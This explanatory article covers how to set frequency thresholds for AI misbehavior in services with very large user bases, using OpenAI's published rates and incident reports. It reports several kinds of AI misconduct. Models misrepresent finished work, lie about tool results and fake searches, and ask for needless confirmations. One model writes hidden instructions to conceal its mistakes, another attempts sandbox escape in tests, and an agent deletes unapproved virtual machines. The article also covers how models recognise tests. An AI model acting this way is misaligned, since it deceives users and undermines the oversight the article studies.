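# Setting frequency thresholds for AI misbehavior in services with hundreds of millions of users

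## Why is a count of incidents not enough?

Developers of large AI models publish commitments about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of these commitments depend on what the model is able to do, which the developer tests before release. A developer can also commit to investigate, restrict a feature or withdraw the model if it misbehaves after release. Misbehavior here means an output or action that breaks the developer's stated rules or goes against the user's evident intent, such as telling a user that work is finished when it is not. Each recorded occurrence in use is an incident.

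The largest AI services answer billions of messages a day. At that volume, some misbehavior is almost certain no matter how carefully the developer trained the model, so a promise to act "if the model misbehaves" needs a threshold for how often that must happen. Choosing the threshold is partly a statistical problem and partly a decision about how much misbehavior to tolerate.

### Conditional commitments and deployment triggers

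A conditional commitment is a developer's promise, made before X has happened, that "if we observe X, we will do Y". In the usual version, described in Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), the developer of a model with capability X delays deployment or further development until risk mitigations Y are in place. Karnofsky's worked example of X, which he calls the tripwire, is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In 2024 the published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included content of this kind.

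A capability is a convenient basis for a promise because it doesn't depend on the number of users. If a model can give expert weapons advice, it has that capability whether it serves one person or a billion. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that the capability exists, but testing for it is hard because a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or with better tools. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

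According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), laboratories need to know how a model is likely to behave, "not just what it can do." A trigger is the condition in a commitment that obliges the developer to act once it is met, and a deployment trigger is one that depends on incidents in use. A proposed policy blueprint, which the AI publication Transformer compared with if-then commitments, had conditions that could be either specific model capabilities or specific demonstrated harms.

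OpenAI adopted a mild incident-based commitment on 16 September 2026. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misbehavior, which it calls misalignment. Any employee may flag a suspected case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and investigators then decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones.

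One flagged case is enough to start this procedure, which works because someone only has to look into the case and perhaps write a report. Staff also filter what enters the process, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish every unusual output. A promise to restrict or withdraw a model after one flagged case would fail almost immediately.

### How many incidents to expect

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Message totals are harder to find. The newest appears to be more than 3 billion user messages a day, from a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item, relays that figure from the American broadcaster CNBC, and Feedough's *OpenAI Statistics* dates it to August 2025. Voronoi cites an OpenAI study that put consumer use at about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025,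 while Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's page, still gives more than 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. OpenAI's own usage data, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but include only shares and rankings.

If today's 1.2 billion users write as often as users did in August 2025, they would send about 5 billion messages a day. That figure is a guess, and the 1.2 billion may include people who use OpenAI products other than ChatGPT.

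The worked examples use a hypothetical service that handles 1 billion turns a day, about a third of ChatGPT's volume in August 2025. A turn is one reply by the model to one user message.

Suppose that each turn has the same small probability p of misbehavior and that N turns take place. The expected number of incidents is N × p. To find the chance of at least one, start from the opposite case. A single turn goes well with probability 1 − p. If turns are independent of each other, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

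1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is very close when p is small, and it depends only on the product Np, the expected number of incidents.

If the model misbehaves once in 100 million turns, the illustrative service will average 10 incidents a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%. If the model misbehaves once in a billion turns, the service will average one incident a day. Some days will have none and others two or three, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

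| True rate of misbehavior | Expected incidents a day, 1 billion turns | Chance of at least one | Expected incidents a day, 10 billion turns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million turns | 10 | 99.995% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |

A low risk on any one day can also add up to many incidents over a year. If the model misbehaves once in 10 billion turns, the service will probably have no incidents on a given day, but it should expect about 36 in a year. Keeping the chance of any incident in a year down to 5% would require the model to misbehave no more than about once in 7 trillion turns.

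The formula for the chance of at least one incident assumes that turns are independent, but they often aren't, because one faulty update or popular prompt can produce a burst of misbehavior. This clustering makes quiet days more common and bad days worse. If the 10 daily incidents always arrived in bursts of ten, with one burst a day on average, the chance of at least one incident on a given day would fall to 63%. The expected count would still be 10, since N × p holds whether or not turns are independent, as long as p is the average over all turns.

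The same arithmetic explains why incidents appear soon after a clean set of tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer might evaluate a model on thousands of examples, while the deployed model might process billions of queries every day. A test of 10,000 representative turns has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the misbehavior that occurs once in 100 million turns. At a billion turns a day, users would encounter it about ten times on the first day. The model need not have changed between the test and the launch, so an early incident is poor evidence that something has gone wrong since the test.

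### Rate, exposure and background rate

A count of incidents is easier to interpret when divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. The result is the rate. The illustrative service has an exposure of 1 billion turns a day, so 10 incidents a day is a rate of 0.001 per 100,000 turns. Turns are an adequate unit here, though another may be better for models that carry out long tasks.

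The background rate is the rate at which a developer expects a known misbehavior to occur when nothing new has gone wrong. It can be far higher than 1 in 100 million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured one category of misbehavior at 35.2 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic, which would be 352,000 incidents a day on the illustrative service. A rate can be expected and still be too high, so a developer that knows its background rate precisely may have every reason to reduce it.

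Growth is the simplest reason to divide incidents by exposure, since ten times as many turns at an unchanged rate produce ten times as many incidents. ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch in November 2022 and reached 1 billion users in July 2026, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users*. Exposure can also grow faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found, in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If a service doubles its users and each user sends 50% more messages, exposure triples.

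Suppose the operator of the illustrative service expects 10 incidents a day and promises to investigate any day with more than 20. If incidents are independent and use is steady, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every two years. If use doubles but the model doesn't change, the expected count rises to 20 a day, and about 44% of days would trigger an investigation.

A fixed count can also miss that a new model is worse than the old one. Say a service has 10 incidents a day, and the operator gives 1% of the traffic, or 10 million turns a day, to a new model that misbehaves ten times as often. The new model produces about one incident a day, so the total rises to roughly 11, an increase that is easy to miss. A full launch would raise the total to 100.

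A count of incidents is the right figure for judging the total harm and the staff needed to deal with it. Ten times as many incidents means about ten times as many people deceived or otherwise let down, even if usage also grew tenfold. But judging whether the model has become worse also requires knowing how much it was used.

### Reading the published counts

Several incident counts from the summer and autumn of 2026 are hard to interpret on their own. The largest comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents occurred in internal testing and in the real world. The total includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave.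 Most of the cases so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Mills takes the number of incidents as a sign that the problem is orders of magnitude more complex than the public record suggests. A caveat in the Axios story weakens this reading: Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of misbehavior can amount to tens of thousands of incidents. The rate depends on the denominator. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs, 1% of 2 million runs, or 2 per 100,000 turns in a single day on the illustrative service. Because the Axios total mixes tests with real use, no single denominator fits it. The total is good evidence that the companies have a great deal to review, but weak evidence of how often a user will encounter misbehavior.

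One figure in the same story does have a denominator. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the task had no solution inside the sandbox. The 1.5% is a true rate, but ordinary users seldom create those conditions, so multiplying it by a day's traffic would not give a meaningful estimate of daily escape attempts.

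OpenAI described in detail each of the six cases it released with its reporting framework, but did not say how often such behavior occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that in one case the company spotted 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work. Whether 27 is many depends on how many summaries the model wrote. OpenAI warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models".

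A count also depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of 141,000 evaluation transcripts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. That is about 2 per 100,000 transcripts. The scan's automated search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, which raised the rate by about a third because the count was so small.

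### Two ways to set the trigger wrongly

A developer that promises to withdraw its model after any incident will have to keep or break that promise within days. On the illustrative service, a model that misbehaves once in 100 million turns has a 99.995% chance of causing an incident on the first day. The developer must then withdraw a model that may be better than the one it replaced, or find a reason not to count the incident. After a few such exceptions, its staff and the public will stop taking the promise seriously.

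*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause AI development if a model shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior. The post argues that companies should now pause because models have done this or come close. Whether or not they should, the condition ignores how often the behavior occurs. A model that deceives a user once in 100 million turns would meet it, as would one that does so once in 100 turns. Nearly every later model with hundreds of millions of users would also meet it, even a far more honest one, so the developer would have no stated way to satisfy the commitment and resume. For some harms, though, a single incident should be enough, because they are so grave that no volume of harmless use offsets them.

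The opposite mistake is to write a trigger that exempts "rare" or "isolated" failures without giving a number. A developer cannot treat each of ten daily incidents as an emergency, but in a service with a billion turns a day, almost any failure is rare. If the illustrative service went from 10 incidents a day to 10,000, the rate would have risen a thousandfold, and 99.999% of turns would still be free of misbehavior. The developer could truthfully call each of those 10,000 incidents isolated, and the commitment would never require it to act.

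A rate threshold is a trigger stated as incidents per unit of exposure, or as a rise in that figure. It avoids both mistakes only if the developer sets the number beforehand. The operator of the illustrative service might promise to investigate if a particular misbehavior occurs more than 0.003 times per 100,000 turns, three times its background rate. That means more than 30 incidents a day at 1 billion daily turns, and more than 300 at 10 billion. Growth in use alone would not bring the measured rate closer to the threshold, and a thousandfold rise in the rate would far exceed it.

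## How often do deployed models misbehave?

The worked examples so far assumed a model that misbehaves once in 100 million turns. Measured rates for familiar kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times higher. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers used automated graders to label samples of real ChatGPT conversations. Figures for agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) are much vaguer.

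### Rates in ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of behavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations involved four successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. GPT-5 Thinking, also an OpenAI model, served as the grader, with separate instructions for each category. It labeled only the last reply in each sampled conversation, so the rates are per 100,000 turns. For categories such as deception, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

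The table covers 12 of the 20 categories for the two most recent models in the study. The GPT-5.2 rates come from about 200,000 conversations between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 rates from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. The last column applies the GPT-5.4 rate to the illustrative service.

| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns | Incidents a day in 1 billion turns |
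|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 | 3.2 million |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 2.6 million |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 | 2.5 million |
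| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 | 2.1 million |
| Sexual content | Writes sexual content that OpenAI's rules forbid | 88.7 | 110.2 | 1.1 million |
| Harassment | Writes abusive or threatening content about a person or group | 56.0 | 63.4 | 634,000 |
| Hate | Writes abusive or violent content about a protected class | 17.9 | 39.0 | 390,000 |
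| Calculator hacking | Uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search | 11.0 | 35.2 | 352,000 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 34.5 | 345,000 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages the user to depend on it in a harmful way | 12.6 | 32.1 | 321,000 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 | 176,000 |
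| Extremism | Praises, recruits for or assists an extremist cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 46,000 |

GPT-5.4's rates for the other eight categories were all below 16 per 100,000 turns. These categories include help with violent crime (15.9), sexual content involving minors (12.3), replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs (5.2) and unsafe help with self-harm (3.7). They also include statements in the model's reasoning that it was in a test (2.2), which aren't misbehavior in themselves.

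The definitions are narrower than some of the names suggest. A statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. The 322.3 figure therefore excludes ordinary factual mistakes, which are most of what people mean when they say a chatbot made something up. In calculator hacking, the sum may well be correct, but the model gives a false impression of how it got the answer.

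Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives examples of such incidents. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work between messages. The user waited for hours before the model admitted this. In another, a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, and the model confidently described a different one. When the user kept questioning the answer, the model said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake nearby.

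GPT-5.4 received about 1,442 labels per 100,000 turns across all categories except statements about being in a test. A single turn can receive several labels, so the share of turns with any misbehavior is at most 1.4% and at least 0.32%, the rate of the largest category. By these graders' count, between one turn in 310 and one in 70 broke a rule or misled the user.

The total would be a poor basis for a trigger because deception and evasion account for nearly four-fifths of the labels. If GPT-5.4's extremism rate rose tenfold, the total would rise by only 3%.

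The largest category, fabricated facts, also has one of the less reliable graders. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, that this grader has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong. The 3.2 million incidents a day in the table could therefore be a considerable overestimate, but a developer could still use the rate to compare models if the grader makes the same mistakes with each.

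### What the sample leaves out

The ChatGPT rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded:

- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products
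- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

The rates also cover only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. They may not hold for the faster models that answer without that step.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these exclusions raise or lower the rates. People may take more sensitive subjects to Temporary Chats, which would make the table's rate of disallowed content too low. Business customers probably ask for less of that content, but they may give the model more tasks whose results it could misreport. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the illustrative service has users much like those in the sample.

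Labeling one reply at a time also misses misbehavior that only shows up over several turns. Sheahan describes a conversation in which the model ended eight replies in a row with the same optional question instead of taking the obvious next step. The user eventually told it to stop. A grader that saw only one of those replies might reasonably find nothing wrong with it.

Sheahan had AI graders look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then asked whether the model had done something to cause it. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Without a base rate, this ratio doesn't show how often violations occur. If 1% of other conversations contain one, the rate in these conversations is about 2%, and if 0.1% do, it is about 0.2%. The graders also found violations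 that users apparently hadn't noticed. A developer that relied on complaints would miss those, and would also be sampling conversations in which violations are unusually common.

### Changes from one model to the next

Across the four models, the rates of some categories changed little while others changed a lot. Unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.6 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 5.5, 5.0 and then 3.7 with GPT-5.4. Hate rose from 11.4 to 38.0, fell to about 18 and rose again to 39.0. Williams and colleagues tracked nine categories of disallowed content through all three model changes. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

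If OpenAI had promised to investigate any category whose rate more than doubled when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, five of the 20 categories would have qualified: lying about tools, calculator hacking, hate, emotional reliance and extremism. The evidence for these increases is uneven. GPT-5.2's extremism rate of 0.9 per 100,000 is about two flagged turns in a sample of 200,000, so a couple of extra flags would have doubled it. Lying about tools rose from roughly 130 flagged turns per 200,000 to more than 400, far too large an increase to be due to sampling chance. Some of that increase might still have come from changes in users' requests or in the product, since rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in service.

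Newer figures are forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI replayed past user conversations, had the new model write the replies, and graded them. Per 100,000 turns, OpenAI predicted 8.6 violations of its harassment policy, about 70 violations for sexual content, and about 20 harmful mental health responses. The same kind of simulation gave GPT-5.5 50 for sexual content and 30 for mental health. OpenAI also expected the new model to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often, and it saw no calculator hacking. These figures cover what the model would write, and other safeguards may block some of it before it reaches the user.

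The harassment figure is 63.4 for GPT-5.4 and 8.6 for GPT-5.5, a drop of more than 85%. On mental health, the same comparison makes GPT-5.5 look almost six times worse. Both changes could be real, but a change in the measuring method seems at least as likely. OpenAI had altered its simulation so much since the previous system card that it considered its GPT-5.5 forecasts and the later GPT-5.5 production rates not comparable. A background rate is only usable with the grader and sampling method that produced it. If the developer changes either, it has to measure the old model again before it can say whether the new one is worse.

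### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI also uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents that its own staff use. It measures misbehavior per trajectory, meaning everything an agent does during a task. According to the news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the common types of misbehavior, including getting around restrictions, deceiving the user and concealing uncertainty, each appeared in less than 1% of trajectories.

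"Less than 1%" is only an upper limit, so the actual rate could be 900 per 100,000 or 9 per 100,000. It is also not directly comparable to the ChatGPT rates, because a trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls and gives the model many more chances to misbehave than a single reply does.

In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity. Assuming a total of at least 10 million, that is at most about 10 per 100,000 trajectories. Many of the alerts came from staff who were trying to provoke misbehavior, so the rate in ordinary work was lower, unless the monitor missed many cases. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a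 hidden plan.

By July the trend had worsened. OpenAI used a monitor to grade the severity of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. In a simulation built from internal work, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI called the absolute rates low but gave no figures in the text. It had seen level 4 actions, which form part of a broader misaligned plan, only in artificial tests of the monitor.

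The rate of incidents alone isn't enough to decide how to respond. In one of these incidents, an employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. This would add as much to the rate as an agent overstating its confidence in a result.

OpenAI advises against treating its internal results as a direct measure of safety for outside users, who use the models differently. Its staff often choose the highest reasoning settings, for example, and OpenAI suspects that the model's persistence at those settings caused some of the increase. The figures are more useful for deciding whether to continue an internal deployment.

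OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had taken unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, including actions outside its sandbox. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that followed whole trajectories before restoring access. It has published no rate for the failures, and nothing in its account suggests that it used one when deciding to pause access. Because the model had few users and the incidents were serious, OpenAI could reasonably act on individual cases.

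### Rates during training

Two further percentages come from the six cases that OpenAI published with its reporting framework in September 2026. All six involved unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used summaries to continue long tasks, and it wrote instructions in them to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

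*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes GPT-5.6 Sol writing instructions to hide its mistakes. This behavior appeared in 2.15% of the model's summaries and in 0.27% of those written by a later model, GPT-6 Astra. A monitor detected it on 9 July, almost six weeks after the training run ended on 30 May.

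The eightfold difference suggests that the later model was better in this respect, if both models had similar tasks and the same monitor read both sets of summaries. Neither figure measures how often the models deceived users. Most ChatGPT replies don't involve a summary, and an instruction to hide a mistake matters only if the model later makes one and follows the instruction. OpenAI says misleading answers had earned higher rewards during training, which encouraged the model to keep misleading across summaries. The 2.15% is therefore a useful warning about the training process. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI found no harm to users.

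### Why test rates are not deployment rates

Test results are easier to find than production rates, and some look alarming. When Opus 5.5 was given a task it could not solve inside its sandbox, it tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. That is equivalent to 1,500 per 100,000, more than four times the highest rate in the ChatGPT table. How often this would happen in real use depends on how often users set such tasks.

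Let q be the share of real tasks that put a model in the tested situation, a the rate of misbehavior in that situation, and b the rate everywhere else. The overall rate in deployment is

r = q × a + (1 − q) × b

A test measures how often the model tries to escape when a task has no permitted solution. Suppose one real task in 100,000 is like this, and the model tries to escape in 1.5% of those. These tasks would then produce 0.015 attempts per 100,000 tasks overall, or 150 in a billion, compared with 15 million if the 1.5% applied to every task. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and a real one could come only from studying how people use the model. The test also doesn't measure how often the model tries to escape during other tasks, so it does not put an upper limit on the rate in deployment.

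OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for the same models. Its "Challenging Prompts" tests use real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI states that the error rates in these tests are not representative of average traffic. The table compares those rates with production rates for GPT-5.4, using the figures from Williams and colleagues.

| Category | Challenging prompts, per 100,000 | ChatGPT traffic, per 100,000 | Test rate ÷ traffic rate |
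|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16,900 | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0 | 4.6 | none |

No single conversion factor would turn the test rates into production rates. Sexual content is the most common of these problems in real traffic but only the third most common in the tests. The tests found no failures for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes without direct physical violence), yet the illustrative service would have about 160,000 incidents a day in those two categories. Test and production rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% in the tests, while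 the production rate fell from about 25 to 15.9 per 100,000.

Hard tasks with a definite score may also encourage cheating that everyday requests do not, and few ChatGPT users give a model such tasks. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, found that discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

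Models can also often recognize a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify the model's transcripts as real use or evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In tests designed to elicit scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was in an evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in production.

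A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, so a low rate of misbehavior in tests is weak evidence that it behaves well in deployment. It might also treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Evidence that the model detected the test does not show which of these happened.

Adversarial tests are still the practical way to study a dangerous behavior that occurs too rarely to show up in a sample of ordinary conversations, and they can reveal that a model is capable of a behavior before it harms anyone. But a developer that used them to set a deployment threshold would be comparing the rate of misbehavior in adversarial tests with the rate in ordinary use. With a threshold of 1.5%, for instance, the illustrative service could have 15 million incidents a day without triggering any action.

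### What other developers publish

Every production rate in the tables comes from OpenAI. No comparable set of rates from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public. Anthropic studied disempowerment in real Claude conversations in January 2026, but it assessed whether a conversation could undermine the user's own judgment, not whether the model broke a rule.

OpenAI's published figures don't show that its models misbehave more than other developers' models, because a developer that publishes nothing could have higher rates. According to ITPro, OpenAI noted in September that the industry has no common framework for disclosing misalignment, so even if a second developer published figures, they might use different categories and graders.

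Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap because they lack access to private conversations, and several of OpenAI's categories depend on the full chain of thought, which the company does not release. A researcher who sees only ChatGPT's reply can check whether a statement is false, but not whether the model's reasoning had indicated that it was false. Even OpenAI's detailed production table stops with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

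## What should incidents be divided by?

The ChatGPT rates are calculated per turn. Turns are easy to count, but a turn can be a one-line answer or an hour of work by an agent, so using a different unit can reverse a comparison between two products.

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 turns and an agent misbehaves in 200. The agent's rate per turn is 20 times higher. But if each agent turn includes 100 tool calls, the agent misbehaves only twice per 100,000 calls. A chatbot turn is a single step, so the agent's rate per step is one fifth of the chatbot's. People who delegate whole tasks should care about the rate per turn, since one bad step can spoil the task. An engineer comparing the reliability of individual steps would use the rate per step.

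### Candidate denominators

The best unit depends on how the harm comes about.

| Denominator | Harm it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up in one person, such as emotional reliance | Counts a person once whether the model misbehaved once or fifty times, and rises when people simply write more |
| Conversations | Misbehavior that shows only over several replies, such as repeated false promises to deliver work | A conversation can be one question or hundreds of messages |
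| Turns | Faults within one reply, such as a fabricated fact | An agent's turn can contain far more work than a chat reply |
| Tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) | Faults that can occur anywhere in a long text, such as invented citations | A wordier model gets a lower rate |
| Tool calls | Unauthorized actions, such as deleting the wrong files | A model that splits a job into more steps gets a lower rate |
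| Agent-hours | Harm that depends on time without supervision, such as an agent drifting from its task | A faster model does more in each hour, and time spent waiting counts as exposure |
| Opportunities | Misbehavior that only certain situations allow, such as lying about a tool's result | Leaves out how often those situations arise |

Tokens and tool calls are risky denominators because the model's style affects how many it uses. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and each reply has 500 tokens, its rate is 0.2 incidents per million tokens. If its successor misbehaves in the same share of replies but writes 1,000 tokens per reply, the rate halves to 0.1, even though users are no better off.

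An opportunity is a situation in which the misbehavior is possible. For example, a model can't lie about a tool's result in a turn without a tool. The rate per turn equals the share of turns that offer an opportunity multiplied by the rate of misbehavior in those turns.

The rate of lies about tools per turn can rise because a model uses tools more often or because it lies more often when it uses them. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of GPT-5.2's turns and 30% of GPT-5.4's involved a tool. The rates per 100,000 turns with a tool would then be almost the same, at 650 for GPT-5.2 and 689 for GPT-5.4, and more frequent tool use would account for most of the increase.

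The reason for the shift would matter too. If users had started asking for more work that needs tools, GPT-5.4 would be about as honest as GPT-5.2. But if GPT-5.4 called tools more often for the same requests, its behavior would have caused the extra incidents, and dividing by opportunities would hide them.

Opportunities can also be hard to count. Logs record which turns used a tool, but not which turns gave the model something to gain by deceiving the user. A classifier would have to find those turns, and its mistakes would affect the denominator as well as the numerator. For most categories, it is more practical to divide by turns and use the rate per opportunity as a check when the per-turn rate changes.

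### Users and messages in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress or attachment, both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages. These figures describe the users' state, so they measure opportunities for misbehavior rather than misbehavior itself.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | User share ÷ message share |
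|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

In the suicide row, the user share counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If both used the same definition, the ratio would be larger than 3. A message share rounded to 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the ratio of 7 could be between about 4 and 15.

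With roughly 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Someone who read only the message shares might expect far fewer. The user shares are larger because one such message is enough to count a person for the week, while everyone's ordinary messages dilute the message share. The two shares are connected by

signs per affected user = (message share ÷ user share) × average messages per user

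Based on the August 2025 figures of 3 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users, the average user sends about 30 messages a week. An affected user would therefore send roughly four messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania, or six with signs of attachment. If these users sent twice as many such messages, the share of messages with these signs would nearly double, but the number of affected users would stay the same.

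The share of users affected is the better measure for harm that builds up over time. OpenAI has acknowledged that signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

To get a usable rate of misbehavior per opportunity, a developer has to label both the situation and the reply in the same sample. Dividing the misbehavior rates by the message shares gives unreliable results. GPT-5 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 turns, and signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in about 50 of every 100,000 messages, which would imply a failure rate of 11% in the relevant exchanges. The same division for emotional reliance, using GPT-5.4's rate of 32.1 and a message share of 30 per 100,000, gives an impossible 107%. One reason is that a model can encourage dependence in a user who shows no sign of attachment. The figures also come from different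 periods and different parts of ChatGPT's traffic, so the 11% is little more trustworthy than the 107%.

OpenAI has measured something close to this, estimating that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate at which replies in challenging mental health conversations fell short of its standards. A drop in the number of distressed users would not by itself lower that rate. But OpenAI published only the relative change, so readers can't tell how often the updated model still fell short.

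### When the mix of use changes

A service can have a rising rate of misbehavior even though its model hasn't changed. Suppose the illustrative service has 10 incidents per 100,000 turns in chat and 200 in agent work, and that agent work makes up 5% of turns. The pooled rate, which covers all turns together, is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 per 100,000 turns

If agent work grows to 15% of turns, the pooled rate becomes

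0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 200 = 38.5 per 100,000 turns

The rate has almost doubled, although the model is just as reliable in chat and in agent work as before. The rate rose because the riskier kind of use now makes up a larger share of the total, not because total use grew.

The first remedy is stratification, which means calculating a separate rate for each kind of use. Here the chat rate stays at 10 and the agent rate at 200, so the operator can see at once that neither has moved. If the operator wants one overall figure, it can standardize the rate by weighting each kind of use by a share that stays fixed from one period to the next:

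standardized rate = (fixed chat share × current chat rate) + (fixed agent share × current agent rate)

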